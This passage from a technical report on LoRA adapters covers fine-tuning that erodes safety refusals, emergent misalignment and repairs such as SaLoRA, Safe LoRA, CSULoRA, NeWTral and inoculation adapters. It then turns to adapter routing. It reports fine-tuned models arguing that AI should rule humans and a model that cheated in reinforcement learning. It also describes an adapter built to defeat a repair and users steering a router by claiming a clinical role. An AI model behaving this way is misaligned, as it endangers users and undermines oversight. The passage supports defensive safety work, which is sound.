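The loss also depends on the training settings. Hsu and colleagues report that training on Alpaca raised Llama-3-8B's compliance by only about 3 points at a suitable learning rate, while Guo and colleagues saw a 39-point rise on its successor with a larger adapter. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial losses in two models after LoRA training only on school mathematics problems. Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, found the effect so inconsistent that they added unsafe examples to their training data to get a reliable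 test. The health service can't predict the damage from the subject of its data, so it has to test every adapter, including the one for summaries.

Selecting examples carefully helps only a little. One explanation for the loss of refusal is that a few unusual examples have gradients that conflict with it. Guo and colleagues therefore picked the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with refusal. After full fine-tuning on these, Llama-3.1-8B still complied with 52.7% of harmful requests, compared with 76.2% after training on a random 100.

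The damaged model still seems to detect harmful requests. When Guo and colleagues translated its intermediate vectors into words, refusal words grew stronger from layer to layer, as they had before training, but words that begin a helpful answer grew even stronger. They also copied the intact model's final-layer vector into the damaged model, which restored 96.9% of the lost preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because that vector almost completely determines the next word.

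Better evidence comes from how easily refusals return. In a Llama model that had received extra refusal training before the harmless fine-tuning, starting each answer with "I'm sorry" cut compliance from 59.6% to 2.1% without changing any weights. After a 100-example fine-tuning run, further training on 10 safety examples brought compliance to zero, and after a 5,000-example run, 50 were enough. Scores on general tests mostly held steady, although one fully fine-tuned model lost 10.6 points on yes-or-no reading questions.

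### How a narrow fault spreads

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that follows from training on a narrow fault. Betley, Tan and colleagues named it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, such as arguing that AI should rule over humans, about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none.

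In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless suggestions about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the resulting models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. A single rank-1 adapter could cause the effect, so keeping an adapter small does not prevent it.

One plausible explanation is that a general disposition is easier to learn than a narrow rule. A model can fit thousands of reckless answers about sport by becoming reckless in general, but it has to learn something more complicated to be reckless only about sport. This is consistent with the adapters that learned to choose risky options and also made the model describe itself as a risk-taker.

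Lost refusals and emergent misalignment need separate tests. A model that has lost its refusals complies with harmful requests, while a misaligned model may give dangerous advice in response to an innocent question. The tests of SaLoRA and of the repairs for finished adapters described below used harmful requests, so they don't show whether these methods also stop emergent misalignment.

### Protecting refusals during training

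The simplest protection is to include refusals in the training data. Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026), in *You Snooze, You Lose*, compared this with regularisation, which adds a penalty to the quantity that training reduces:

L = L_task + λR

R can measure how badly the model answers a set of safety examples, or how far its predictions have drifted from the base model's. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. Fidelity in this table is the similarity between each adapter's answers to ordinary questions and those of the unprotected adapter:

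| Training method | Compliance (%) | Fidelity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 71.4 | – |
| Safety examples mixed into the data | 2.0 | 88.2 |
| Penalty on safety examples | 6.0 | 90.3 |
| Penalty on drift from the base model | 71.2 | 89.4 |

The drift penalty could not have helped in this experiment, because Arazzi and colleagues worked with base models that had never learned to refuse, so there was no refusal behaviour to preserve. The health service would start from a chat model that already refuses, where such a penalty could do more.

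Mixing safety examples into the training data works only if there are enough of them. Hsu and colleagues added 10 to a set of 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 deliberately harmful examples, and compliance fell from 45.5% to 10.3%. Adding 10 to the 50,098 Alpaca examples reduced it only from 86.7% to 80%.

SaLoRA, the method of Li and colleagues, builds the protection into the adapter. It first runs about 300 harmful prompts with safe answers through the model and records the output of each weight matrix that will receive an adapter. Singular value decomposition then finds the 32 strongest directions in those outputs, which form the columns of a matrix U. During training, the adapter's contribution passes through a fixed matrix C:

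C = I − UUᵀ, so the side branch adds CBAx instead of BAx

I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Subtracting UUᵀ from it removes the part of the adapter's output that lies along the 32 directions, so the adapter can't directly alter the signals the layer produces for harmful prompts.

This filter makes training harder. SaLoRA compensates by starting A and B from values calculated on the task's own data. Without those starting values, it scored below ordinary LoRA. The preparation took about seven minutes before a three-hour training run. Saved adapters are twice the usual size because the file also contains the starting values.

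After training on Alpaca at rank 32, Llama-2-7B complied with 4.4% of harmful requests with SaLoRA and 31.7% with ordinary LoRA. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 1.4% and 8.7%. Mistral-7B complied with 47.8% before any training, 36.5% after training with SaLoRA and 71.7% after training with LoRA. SaLoRA did not reduce task performance relative to LoRA. After separate training on common-sense questions, Llama-2-7B averaged 62.3% with SaLoRA and 60.5% with LoRA.

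However, Li and colleagues took the prompts for building the filter and those for testing it from the same collection. SaLoRA did much worse in tests by Arazzi and colleagues, where compliance was 54.5% with SaLoRA and 54.1% without it.

### Repairing a finished adapter

A developer who downloads an adapter usually can't retrain it, because the training data is missing. Several methods edit the finished weights instead. Safe LoRA, layer pruning and CSULoRA all need two versions of the base model, one from before its developer turned it into a chat model and one from after. For each weight matrix, they calculate the difference

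V = W_chat − W_pretrained

and treat V as a guide to the changes that produced safe behaviour. This is a rough guide, since the same training also taught the model to hold a conversation and follow instructions.

Safe LoRA multiplies the adapter's update ΔW (the product BA) by a matrix made from V:

ΔW′ = CΔW, where C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

Here ‖V‖ is the overall size of V, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Multiplying the update ΔW by C keeps the parts that lie along V's strongest directions and shrinks the rest. The method does this only in layers where ΔW and CΔW have a low cosine similarity, which is where the adapter has departed furthest from V. The method needs no data or training.

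On Llama-2-7B, Hsu and colleagues changed about 11% of the adapter's layers. After training on 1,000 harmless dialogue summaries, this reduced compliance with harmful requests from 9.7% to 3.9% and slightly raised the summaries' word overlap with reference versions, from 49.6% to 51.0%. When the data included 100 harmful examples, compliance fell from 45.5% to 8.8% and overlap fell by 0.9 points. Llama-3-8B needed changes to about 35% of its layers. The adapter trained on harmless data had done little damage there, so the method lowered compliance by only 0.3 points, which did not justify losing 1.4 points of overlap.

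Because C also reduces the size of an update, part of Safe LoRA's effect may come from weakening the adapter. In *Safe Pruning LoRA*, Ao, Dong and colleagues (2025) obtained similar results by deleting layers from the adapter, which also makes it smaller. Their method, SPLoRA, measures the distance between each layer's update and its projection onto the directions in V, compares it with the adapter's average, and removes the layers with the largest distances relative to that average.

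Ao and colleagues tested SPLoRA on four models trained on 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples. Compliance fell from 25.3% to 6.9% on Llama-2-7B, from 22.5% to 5.7% on Llama-3.2-1B, from 23.5% to 8.9% on Llama-3-8B and from 70.5% to 25.6% on Gemma-7B. Word overlap dropped by 0.2 points on Llama-2-7B and rose on the other three models.

CSULoRA makes a gentler change. A weight matrix has input directions and output directions, and the method finds the main ones of each kind in V. It then splits ΔW into four parts: the part that lies within both sets of directions, the part within the input set only, the part within the output set only, and the part within neither. The part within both stays as it is. CSULoRA multiplies each of the others by

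γ = 1 / (1 + E / E_ref)

where E is the sum of the squared entries in that part. E_ref is the same sum for the part within both sets, plus 5% of the total for all four parts. Suppose the four sums are 1 (both), 2 (input only), 2 (output only) and 5 (neither). E_ref is then 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The two middle parts shrink to 43% of their original size and the last part to 23%. The formula gives the smallest change to the adapter under a penalty on the suspect parts, and a final step compresses the result back to the adapter's original rank.

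Marchenko Breneur and colleagues compared the repairs after training two models on 19,000 examples of following detailed instructions and 1,000 unsafe examples. "Task" is the average score on IFEval, a test of whether answers obey explicit requirements such as length and format. AlignGuard is a regularisation method, and RESTA adds a "safety vector" to the weights:

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B: task (%) | Llama-3.2-3B: compliance (%) | Gemma-3-4B: task (%) | Gemma-3-4B: compliance (%) |
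|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 73.6 | 2.7 | 76.5 | 2.5 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 83.0 | 60.6 | 84.4 | 48.9 |
| AlignGuard | 81.8 | 71.5 | 84.4 | 49.2 |
| SaLoRA | 81.6 | 40.6 | 85.0 | 54.6 |
| Safe LoRA | 80.9 | 62.1 | 85.1 | 4.0 |
| SPLoRA | 81.2 | 52.3 | 86.8 | 50.2 |
| RESTA | 66.5 | 5.2 | 63.6 | 6.5 |
| CSULoRA | 79.2 | 1.7 | 85.8 | 1.4 |

CSULoRA restored refusals on both models and lost at most 3.8 points on the task. Safe LoRA worked on one model and failed on the other, which suggests that its similarity threshold needs adjusting for each model. The comparison used the other methods' default settings and built SaLoRA's filter from 64 safety examples instead of about 300, so those methods might have done better with tuning. It also used one random seed, counted refusals by matching phrases, and did not check whether the answers were harmful.

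### Translating an adapter into a safer one

Arazzi and colleagues doubt that one set of directions can repair every adapter. They trained pairs of adapters on the same data, with and without added safety examples, and calculated the change in weights that made each adapter safe. Between subjects such as medicine and law, these changes had an average cosine similarity of 0.028, so they were almost unrelated. However, the base models had never learned to refuse, so each change had to add refusals from scratch. Restoring refusals that a chat model already had may require changes that are more alike across subjects.

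Their method, NeWTral (Neural Weight Translation), trains networks to predict the safe adapter's weights from the unsafe adapter's. The training set came from eight professional subjects with ten datasets each. One translator makes small changes and preserves expertise. The other makes large changes and pushes every adapter towards nearly the same weights, which restores refusals but erases much of what the adapter had learned. A gate blends the two for each weight matrix:

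W_new = (1 − g)T_small(W) + gT_large(W)

The gate uses simple statistics of the matrix, such as its mean and variance, to set g between 0 and 1. NeWTral cut average compliance from about 70% to 13% across seven models with up to 72 billion weights. Accuracy on questions in the adapters' own subjects fell by 3.7 points, compared with 2.8 points for adapters trained with safety examples from the start.

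The other repairs did much worse in the same test. Safe LoRA reduced compliance from 71.4% to 53.7%. Starting from chat models, SPLoRA reduced compliance from 54.1% to 46.8%, and CSULoRA reduced it to 43.6%. Compliance was far lower in the *CSULoRA* experiments, at 1.7% and 1.4% respectively. Each of these repair methods has looked best in the paper that introduced it, so a developer should treat the published rankings as provisional.

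NeWTral also worked less well on adapters from outside its own training set-up. On 14 adapters from a public library, the share of answers that were both harmful and coherent fell from 49.2% to 34.9%. Twelve adapters improved, and the other two became worse by 4 and 6 points. A publisher who has a copy of the translator can design an adapter to defeat it. In a test of this attack, the translated adapter answered 85.0% of harmful questions, compared with 2.5% without the attack.

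Users of NeWTral need no data, but someone has to train a translator for their exact base model using dozens of adapter pairs. The health service trains its own adapters and can choose what goes into them. In Arazzi and colleagues' comparison, mixing in safety examples gave lower compliance and slightly higher fidelity than NeWTral. Repairing an adapter makes more sense when it comes from someone else.

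### Inoculation adapters

When the training data itself contains the unwanted behaviour, a developer would normally remove the bad examples. Sometimes this is impossible, because the fault runs through every example or nobody can reliably detect it. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, propose a method for such data from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation:

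1. Train an adapter, the inoculation adapter, on examples that show only the unwanted trait.
2. Attach it to the base model and freeze it. Train a second adapter, the task adapter, on the real data, which shows both the wanted and the unwanted trait.
3. Discard the inoculation adapter and use only the task adapter.

During the second step the model's weights are W + ΔW_inoculation + ΔW_task, and training changes only the last term. The finished system uses W + ΔW_task.

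The method works on the errors that drive training. For each possible next token v, the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's score for that token is

p_v − y_v

where p_v is the probability that the model gives to v, and y_v is 1 for the token that actually comes next and 0 for all others. Suppose the next word in a training answer is reckless and the base model gives it a probability of 0.1. The error is 0.9 in size, and training pushes the task adapter to make the word more likely. If the inoculation adapter has already raised the probability to 0.9, the error is only 0.1, so the push is a ninth as strong. Features that the inoculation adapter doesn't predict still produce large errors, and the task adapter learns them. Riché and colleagues found that the loss at the start of task training was indeed lower with the inoculation adapter attached.

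Control experiments support this explanation. A frozen adapter with random weights of the same overall size made almost no difference. An adapter trained on an unrelated trait suppressed the unwanted trait somewhat, but much less than the matching adapter did. The unrelated adapter also weakened the wanted trait, perhaps because the model had learned to show both traits only when that adapter was present.

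The same dependence can weaken the wanted trait in the ordinary version of the method, and the two gated variants are meant to reduce this. In the gated inoculation adapter, a small trained component takes each token's vector as input and turns down parts of the frozen adapter where they don't help. The complementary-gated version also adds gates to the task adapter, which work in opposition to those on the inoculation adapter. All the gates and the inoculation adapter are discarded at the end of training.

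### Speaking French without the recklessness

In one experiment, Riché and colleagues took Turner and colleagues' dataset of reckless extreme-sports advice and used GPT-4.1 to translate the answers into French. They wanted the task adapter to teach answering in French without causing emergent misalignment. To train the inoculation adapter, they had a model rewrite the answers in 5,000 ordinary conversations from another dataset to be extremely misaligned. They then trained the task adapter for Qwen2.5-7B on the French sports advice, with the inoculation adapter attached and frozen.

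The test used 48 questions fixed in advance, with 10 answers to each. The plain and gated versions both reduced misalignment more than inoculation prompting did, and the model spoke French about as often. The complementary-gated version performed about the same as inoculation prompting.

The adapters build on an older method called inoculation prompting, in which the developer adds an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training and removes it afterwards. Riché and colleagues cite a 2025 result in which the method cut emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in a model that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. However, a prompt can only elicit behaviour that the model can produce and does not refuse.

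A second French experiment shows this limit. Every training answer was in French, written in a cipher that shifted the first letter of each word by 7 places in the alphabet, the second by 8, and so on, so that "oui" became "vcr". The model was meant to learn French but not the cipher. No prompt could make the model use a cipher it had never learned, and inoculation prompting failed to stop it from learning this one. With any of the three kinds of inoculation adapter, the model learned to speak French without reliably picking up the cipher, although it had never seen a plain French word in training.

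### Results over nine setups

Riché and colleagues ran nine such experiments on models from five families (Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2). The unwanted traits included flattery, hate speech, poetic style and emergent misalignment from sports, medical and financial advice. Among the wanted ones were technical vocabulary, academic references and statements of confidence. The average results were as follows:

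| Method | What happens during training | Unwanted trait | Wanted trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculation prompting | A prompt asks for the unwanted trait | Suppressed less than with a plain inoculation adapter | Kept better than with a plain inoculation adapter |
| Preventative steering | A steering vector pushes the model towards the unwanted trait | Suppressed less than with a plain or gated adapter | Kept better than with a plain inoculation adapter |
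| Concept ablation | The software removes directions linked to the unwanted trait from the activations | Weaker combination of the two than with inoculation adapters | Weaker combination of the two than with inoculation adapters |
| KL regularisation | A penalty keeps the model close to the base model on neutral text | Worst combination overall | Worst combination overall |
| Plain inoculation adapter | A frozen adapter supplies the unwanted trait | Strongest suppression | Partly lost |
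| Gated version | Gates turn the frozen adapter down where it doesn't help | Suppressed more than with preventative steering | Kept about as well as with preventative steering |
| Complementary-gated version | Gates control both adapters | Suppressed about as much as with preventative steering | Kept about as well as with no protection |

Riché and colleagues designed three of the nine experiments around traits that a prompt can't bring out, which favoured inoculation adapters. These traits were the cipher, hate speech in a model trained to refuse it, and flattery in a model that had not learned to follow instructions. Inoculation prompting was among the worst methods on these three, preventative steering worked on two, and all the inoculation adapters did well. However, the comparison also gave the older methods an advantage by using the best of three KL regularisation settings in each experiment,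 and the best of three prompts for prompting and steering on emergent misalignment.

The researchers caution that the data can't establish how much better the adapters are than prompting or steering, because results varied so much between experiments that the confidence intervals for the averages are wide. The intervals for single experiments on emergent misalignment are probably too narrow, because they are calculated as if 480 answers to 48 questions were independent.

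### Triggers that remain

Inoculation prompting tends to leave phrases that trigger the unwanted trait in a model that otherwise seems repaired, because the model learns to connect the trait with the training prompt. After training with a prompt about a malicious, evil assistant, even "You are not a malicious, evil assistant" can bring the trait back. So can prompts that share the training prompt's keywords or sentence structure, or that mention the subject of the training data.

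Discarding an inoculation adapter removes what the model might have connected with the trait. In three experiments where inoculation prompting left triggers, the researchers found no new ones with the plain version. The gated version left weak triggers in one experiment, and the complementary-gated version left clear ones in two, though weaker than those from prompting. An automated search with Petri, a tool that holds test conversations with a model, found no new triggers in models trained with the plain or gated versions. Riché and colleagues call this weak evidence, since a search can miss triggers. They also warn that patterns in the task's subject matter may still act as triggers, and that the method doesn't remove any that the base model already had.

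Nobody has yet tested inoculation adapters with reinforcement learning. In that setting the model learns from its own answers, so a frozen adapter that encourages bad behaviour would change which answers the model generates, a problem inoculation prompting has already caused.

For the health service, removing faulty examples is still the first choice. An inoculation adapter would suit a fault that runs through the whole dataset, such as old answers that agree too readily with the clinician's assumptions. The service could train it on invented flattering answers about unrelated subjects, since inoculation adapters trained on other material worked about as well as ones trained on the task's own questions. The service would then need to check that the clinicians' adapter still produced its dose tables, because the plain version of an inoculation adapter can also weaken wanted behaviour.

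## Choosing one adapter for each request

Once the health service has its three adapters, a router has to pick one whenever a request arrives. The router can be a line of code that checks which page the request came from, or a language model that reads the request and decides. More complex routers can handle requests that simpler ones can't, but each has its own way of choosing wrongly:

| Router | When it is enough | How it fails |
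|---|---|---|
| The application states the task | Pages, logins or buttons already identify the context | A user wants something the page wasn't built for |
| A written rule | Requests carry a reliable marker, such as an attached record | People word the same request in many ways |
| A trained classifier | The library rarely changes, and every adapter has labelled requests | It can be confident about requests unlike any it has seen |
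| Matching to stored examples or descriptions | The library grows often, and its adapters cover different subjects | Adapters that receive the same questions look alike |
| A language model picks from a list | Requests need interpreting, and the list is short | It misses needs that the request doesn't name |

### The design choices

*A Survey on Model MoErging* (Yadav, Raffel and colleagues, 2024) reviews a few dozen systems that reuse separately trained models or adapters. "MoErging" combines "mixture of experts" (MoE) with "merging". The survey groups the systems partly by what data the router needs, how often it selects experts and how many it activates.

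The available data often determines which routing methods are possible. Some routers need examples from each adapter's training set, some need examples of the target task or a general collection of tasks, and some need no data. People who publish adapters seldom publish the training data, so many methods can't be used with downloaded adapters. The health service has its own data, but a router that stores real patient requests would create another file to protect. The router could instead use the invented records from the summary adapter's training set.

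A router can select adapters once for a whole task, once for each request or for every token, and it can make a separate selection in each layer. It can activate one adapter, a few or all of them. If it activates several, the system has to combine their outputs or average their weights. The health service should start with one adapter per request, because a blend of the public and clinicians' adapters might give doses with too little caution.

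Yadav and colleagues also found that researchers rarely compared similar routers with each other and that very few of the methods were in practical use in 2024. They suggest that many methods lacked easy-to-use software and that developers couldn't tell which one suited their case.

### When the application already knows

The health service's login and summary button already identify the context, so the application can pass it on directly. In one version of *Adaptive Minds*, the serving software gives each adapter its own model name, and a program activates an adapter by putting that name in the request's "model" field. Choosing an adapter this way takes no extra computation, and the wording of a request can't cause a wrong choice.

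Choosing the adapter by page fails when one page serves several purposes. A nurse on the clinicians' page may want a plain explanation to give to a patient, which the public adapter is meant to produce. A second button for these explanations would be more reliable than a router that predicts the right adapter from the text.

Keyword rules are much less accurate. *Adaptive Minds* reports a test with 30 adapters and 60 requests written for the test, in which keyword matching chose the right adapter only 31.7% of the time. In an earlier test with five adapters, it was right 48.3% of the time. A rule that checks a fact, such as whether the user has opened a patient's record, does not depend on how the request is worded.

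A classifier learns the rule from labelled requests. ual-adapter's *LoRA Dispatcher*, a piece of open documentation, describes a typical design. A sentence encoder turns the request into an embedding e, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and logistic regression gives each adapter k a probability:

p_k = exp(w_k · e + b_k) / Σ_j exp(w_j · e + b_j)

Training sets the weights w and the constants b. The developer can require a minimum probability before any adapter switches on. But the probabilities always add up to 1 across the known adapters, so a request for a poem could still get 0.95 for one of them. Adding a "none of these" class, trained on requests that no adapter should handle, reduces this risk. The gate in PRISM, the persona system, is a classifier with two outcomes, adapter on or off.

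### Matching a request to stored examples

Matching by embeddings avoids training a classifier. Sentence encoders give texts with similar meanings embeddings that point in similar directions, so a router can look for the adapter whose usual requests are closest to the new one. Cassano, Brzozowski and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Adapter Routing with Fine-Tuning Task Embeddings*, built a router of this kind called ARIADNE. With a threshold added, the procedure is:

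1. Collect typical requests for each adapter and calculate their embeddings.
2. Average the embeddings to get a centroid, which represents the adapter. ARIADNE uses five centroids per adapter, each from 500 requests, because a single average can hide differences within a task.
3. When a request arrives, calculate its embedding e.
4. Calculate the cosine similarity between e and each centroid.
5. Choose the adapter with the highest similarity. If even the highest is below the threshold, use no adapter.

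Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but three are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the centroids are (0.8, 0.6, 0) for public enquiries, (0.6, 0.8, 0) for clinicians and (0, 0.6, 0.8) for record summaries. Each has length 1. A request to summarise a record has the embedding (0.1, 0.5, 0.9), whose length is 1.034. Its similarity to the records centroid is

(0.1 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.8) / (1.034 × 1) = 1.02 / 1.034 ≈ 0.99

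The same calculation for three requests, with a threshold of 0.6, gives:

| Request | Embedding | Public | Clinicians | Records | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Summarise this patient's record" | (0.1, 0.5, 0.9) | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.99 | Records |
| "Is ibuprofen safe with warfarin?" | (0.7, 0.7, 0.1) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.50 | Tie |
| "Write a poem about the sea" | (0.5, −0.5, 0.7) | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.26 | No adapter |

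The poem matches no adapter well, so the base model answers it alone. The ibuprofen question matches two adapters equally. A real encoder would rarely produce an exact tie, but any small difference would come from the wording, as with ELREA, and would be poor evidence of who was asking. A router can detect such cases by requiring a minimum gap between the two best scores, and use the login to choose when the gap is too small.

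Choosing the threshold requires testing several values on a set of labelled requests, including some that no adapter should handle. A value chosen for one encoder may not suit another, because some encoders give almost any two texts a high similarity score.

ARIADNE has no threshold and always picks an adapter. It picked the one trained for the task 85% of the time from a library of 23 adapters and 89.7% of the time from a library of 44. On Llama-3.2-1B, its answers were 97.4% as accurate as those the matching adapters would have given, because wrong picks tended to be adapters for closely related tasks. On Qwen2.5-3B, they were 90.2% as accurate. The health service can't count on errors being this mild, because its two most easily confused adapters are meant to behave differently.

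The experiments also show why a router should be able to choose no adapter. On a group of reasoning tasks, Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.63 without an adapter and 0.55 with the adapters trained for those tasks, so a router that always picked the matching adapter would have lowered the score.

Cassano and colleagues made a second router, GRACE, for adapters that come without training data. GRACE has the adapted model write 3,000 sentences, starting from the position where a user's message would begin, and exaggerates the difference between the adapted and base models' predictions during generation. It calculates its centroids from these sentences, which often reproduce the instructions from the adapter's training set word for word. GRACE picked the matching adapter 42% of the time on the 1-billion-weight model, and 55% and 62% of the time on the 3-billion and 32-billion models.

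GRACE did worst on adapters trained with identical instructions, because the sentences they generated were nearly the same. GRACE also shows that someone who can see a model's next-token probabilities may be able to recover parts of its training prompts, which is another reason to keep real patient records out of those prompts.

### Routing through tasks

ARIADNE assumes that each adapter is the best one for the requests it was trained on. LoRAuter, the January 2026 system from *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations*, tests this. It uses a collection of tasks, each with up to 200 labelled examples, and finds the adapter that scores highest on each task. To save time, it tries every adapter on a few examples, discards the weakest and tries the rest on more. This takes less than half as many evaluations as testing every adapter on the same number of examples.

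When a request arrives, LoRAuter compares its embedding with one average embedding per task. It takes the three most similar tasks, looks up their adapters and adds the adapters' outputs, giving larger weights to closer matches. The number of comparisons therefore depends on the number of tasks, regardless of how many adapters the library has. LoRAuter does not need the adapters' training data, but it uses a sentence encoder that other researchers had already trained for choosing adapters.

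The main test used 48 adapters, each trained on a different task, for Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights. A score of 100% means doing as well as the adapter trained for the task. For unfamiliar tasks, the researchers removed that adapter and the task's examples:

| Router | Basis for the choice | Familiar, 7B | Familiar, 13B | Unfamiliar, 7B | Unfamiliar, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
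| LoraHub | A fixed mixture learned for each task | 68.6 | 68.2 | 67.8 | 66.1 |
| SpectR | The adapters' weights | 74.2 | 75.1 | 66.3 | 69.9 |
| Arrow | The adapters' weights | 82.5 | 85.7 | 82.0 | 83.2 |
| LoraRetriever | The adapters' training examples | 92.9 | 95.6 | 83.2 | 85.9 |
| LoRAuter, one adapter | Task examples | 99.0 | 95.2 | 81.8 | 78.3 |
| LoRAuter, three adapters | Task examples | 101.2 | 98.8 | 88.4 | 86.8 |

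LoRAuter beat LoraRetriever on unfamiliar tasks by 5.2 points with the smaller model but only 0.9 with the larger one. Much of its advantage on familiar tasks came from how it combined adapters. Keeping LoraRetriever's choice of adapters but using LoRAuter's weighting raised the 7B model's score from 92.9% to 98.6%.

The one-adapter results are closest to the health service's plan. A single adapter did nearly as well as three on familiar tasks but much worse on unfamiliar ones, where no adapter in the library fits and several partial matches can make up for one another's weaknesses. When the researchers restored the unfamiliar task's examples but still withheld its adapter, the one-adapter score on the 7B model rose from 81.8% to 88.4%. A few labelled examples of a new kind of request can therefore improve routing before anyone trains an adapter for it.

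LoRAuter also worked when 1,567 public adapters replaced the 48 purpose-made ones, scoring 85.7% on unfamiliar tasks with the 7B model. A library of public adapters would still need safety tests.

These percentages compare routers with the matching adapter, so they don't show whether routing beats using no adapter. *LoRAWeaver* (D Souza, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) provides that comparison for the same kinds of adapters. Its router passes the request through every adapter and compares the direction of each adapter's output with that adapter's usual output direction on its own task. On seven reasoning tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard collection, Llama-2-7B scored 39.3% without an adapter, 40.5% with LoRAWeaver and 36.3% with LoraRetriever. Five of the seven routers did worse than the base model at this size, although five did better than the base model at 13B.

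Routing helped more on MMLU, the general knowledge test, where the 7B model scored 30.2% alone and between 42.3% and 49.3% with routers. Some of that gain may come from answering in the required format. The same base model scored zero on two mathematics tests, which suggests that the scoring program couldn't read its answers. D Souza and colleagues did not test LoRAuter, so their results don't show which of the two systems is better.

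### Matching a request to written descriptions

A developer who has no examples can describe each adapter in words. *JevSoup* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, September 2026) tested this with a card for each adapter, giving its name and a short description of what it can do. Jev, a separate model from TypeSafe AI, reads the request and the cards and returns a probability for each adapter without writing any text. JevSoup takes the two most probable adapters, removes the part of the second that overlaps with the first, and gives them equal weight.

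The library had 14 adapters, each for a different task in language understanding, question answering or common-sense reasoning. The test had 19,477 multiple-choice questions from the same 14 tasks. Every router in the comparison picked two adapters, and the scores are average accuracy over the tasks, in per cent:

| Router | Basis for the choice | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
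| No adapter | – | 58.1 | 64.1 | 68.2 |
| LoGo | Size of each adapter's effect on the request | 68.7 | 71.4 | 75.9 |
| Arrow | The adapters' weights | 69.1 | 72.7 | 76.5 |
| AdapterSoup | Training examples | 69.2 | 73.6 | 76.9 |
| Adaptive Minds | Descriptions read by the base model | 69.8 | 74.1 | 77.1 |
| JevSoup | Descriptions read by Jev | 70.9 | 75.3 | 77.3 |

The two routers that used descriptions did best, which is encouraging for developers who have only descriptions to work with. But the choice of adapters contributed little to the scores. On the 4B model, a random pair of adapters reached 72.4%, which was about three quarters of JevSoup's gain over using no adapter. Jev's single best choice scored only 0.8 points higher, at 73.2%. The tasks probably had enough in common that almost any adapter helped.

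Wang and colleagues did not test unfamiliar tasks, since every question belonged to a task with its own adapter. Their results also provide little evidence about adapters with opposite behaviours, for which a random pair could be harmful. The health service could still use cards to separate record summaries from clinical questions. The public adapter's card, "answers medicine questions for the public", is less useful because it describes the reader, and the request may not reveal who the reader is.

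### Letting the base model choose

The base model can choose the adapter itself by reading the descriptions. In *Adaptive Minds*, the software builds a prompt from the user's request and a list of adapters with their names, descriptions and keywords. The base model, with no adapter active, replies with one name. If that name is not on the list, the software uses a safe default. Adding an adapter only requires a new entry in the list.

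On the 60 requests where keyword matching scored 31.7%, the base model chose correctly 98.3% of the time. Those requests named their subject clearly, however. The researchers also tried existing sets of questions whose wording they had not controlled:

| Type of request | Sent to the matching adapter (%) |
|---|---|
| Removing personal details from text | 93 |
| Writing shell commands | 97 |
| Drawing sequence diagrams | 96 |
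| Writing text-search patterns | 94 |
| Plain questions meant to become database queries in SPARQL | 23 |
| Plain requests meant to become calls to other software | 1 |

Requests of the last two types don't indicate what kind of output they need. "Find me a flight from SFO to JFK" doesn't mention software calls, so the model usually answered without an adapter. The researchers defend this because a person who asks a plain question normally wants a plain answer. The SPARQL figure is uncertain because another table in the same work gives 95% for what appear to be the same questions.

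A keyword check predicted these failures. None of the 100 requests in either weak set contained any of the adapter's listed keywords, while at least 85% of the requests in the four strong sets did. The health service could run this check on its own logs. A doctor who types "Anything I should know before I see Mrs Patel?" wants a record summary but doesn't use the word "summary", so a router like this one might miss the request.

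When the right adapter existed and the model found it, routing scored almost as well as using that adapter directly. On a test of writing SQL database queries, the base model scored 12.3%, the matching adapter 41.7% and the routed system 39.7%. Routing could lower scores sharply when no adapter matched the task. On 198 graduate-level science questions, it reduced the score of Qwen2.5-7B from 33.8% to 13.1%. The router had sent 168 of the questions to adapters trained to write long explanations, and their responses often didn't end with the answer in the required form. Routing left the score of another model, Qwen3.5-9B, unchanged.

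In a second mode, the base model uses adapters as tools. It can query one adapter, read the output, query another and then write the final answer itself. This brought Qwen2.5-7B's score back to 32.5% on the first 80 science questions it tried. But the base model's rewriting could undo the behaviour that an adapter was trained to produce. For example, a record summary may lose its fixed headings.

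A list of 30 adapters is still short. Choosing among software tools is a similar problem, and in a conference talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Sohail reported that models' accuracy fell from about 78% with 10 tools to 40% with about 100 and 13.6% with 741. Narrowing the list by meaning before the model chose kept accuracy above 83%. Sohail gave too few details for others to check the figures, but an embedding search followed by a choice from the best few matches is a reasonable design for a large adapter library.

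### Who should control the choice

When adapters differ in caution, a router that reads the request gives the user some control over how cautious the answer is. If a member of the public adds "I am a ward pharmacist", the request's embedding moves towards the clinicians' centroid, and a language model acting as the router is more likely to pick the clinicians' adapter. A parent who copies a technical sentence from a hospital letter can have the same effect by accident. A pasted document could also contain instructions aimed at the router.

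The routing experiments above did not test for this, because their adapters differed mainly in subject. *Adaptive Minds* notes that the same mechanism could choose between an adapter that detects sensitive material and one that produces it, and recommends access controls.

When the account determines the adapter, the choice doesn't depend on what the user writes. The health service's server has to fill in the model name after checking the login, because if the user's browser sends the name, anyone who can edit the request can ask for the clinicians' adapter.

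The drawback is that an account is a crude guide to what someone needs. A pharmacist using the public page at home gets the simplified answer, and a clinician may want plain language for a patient. The service can allow for this by letting anyone switch to a more cautious adapter, while requiring a verified login for a less cautious one. The account then sets which adapters are available, and a router that reads the text can choose among them:

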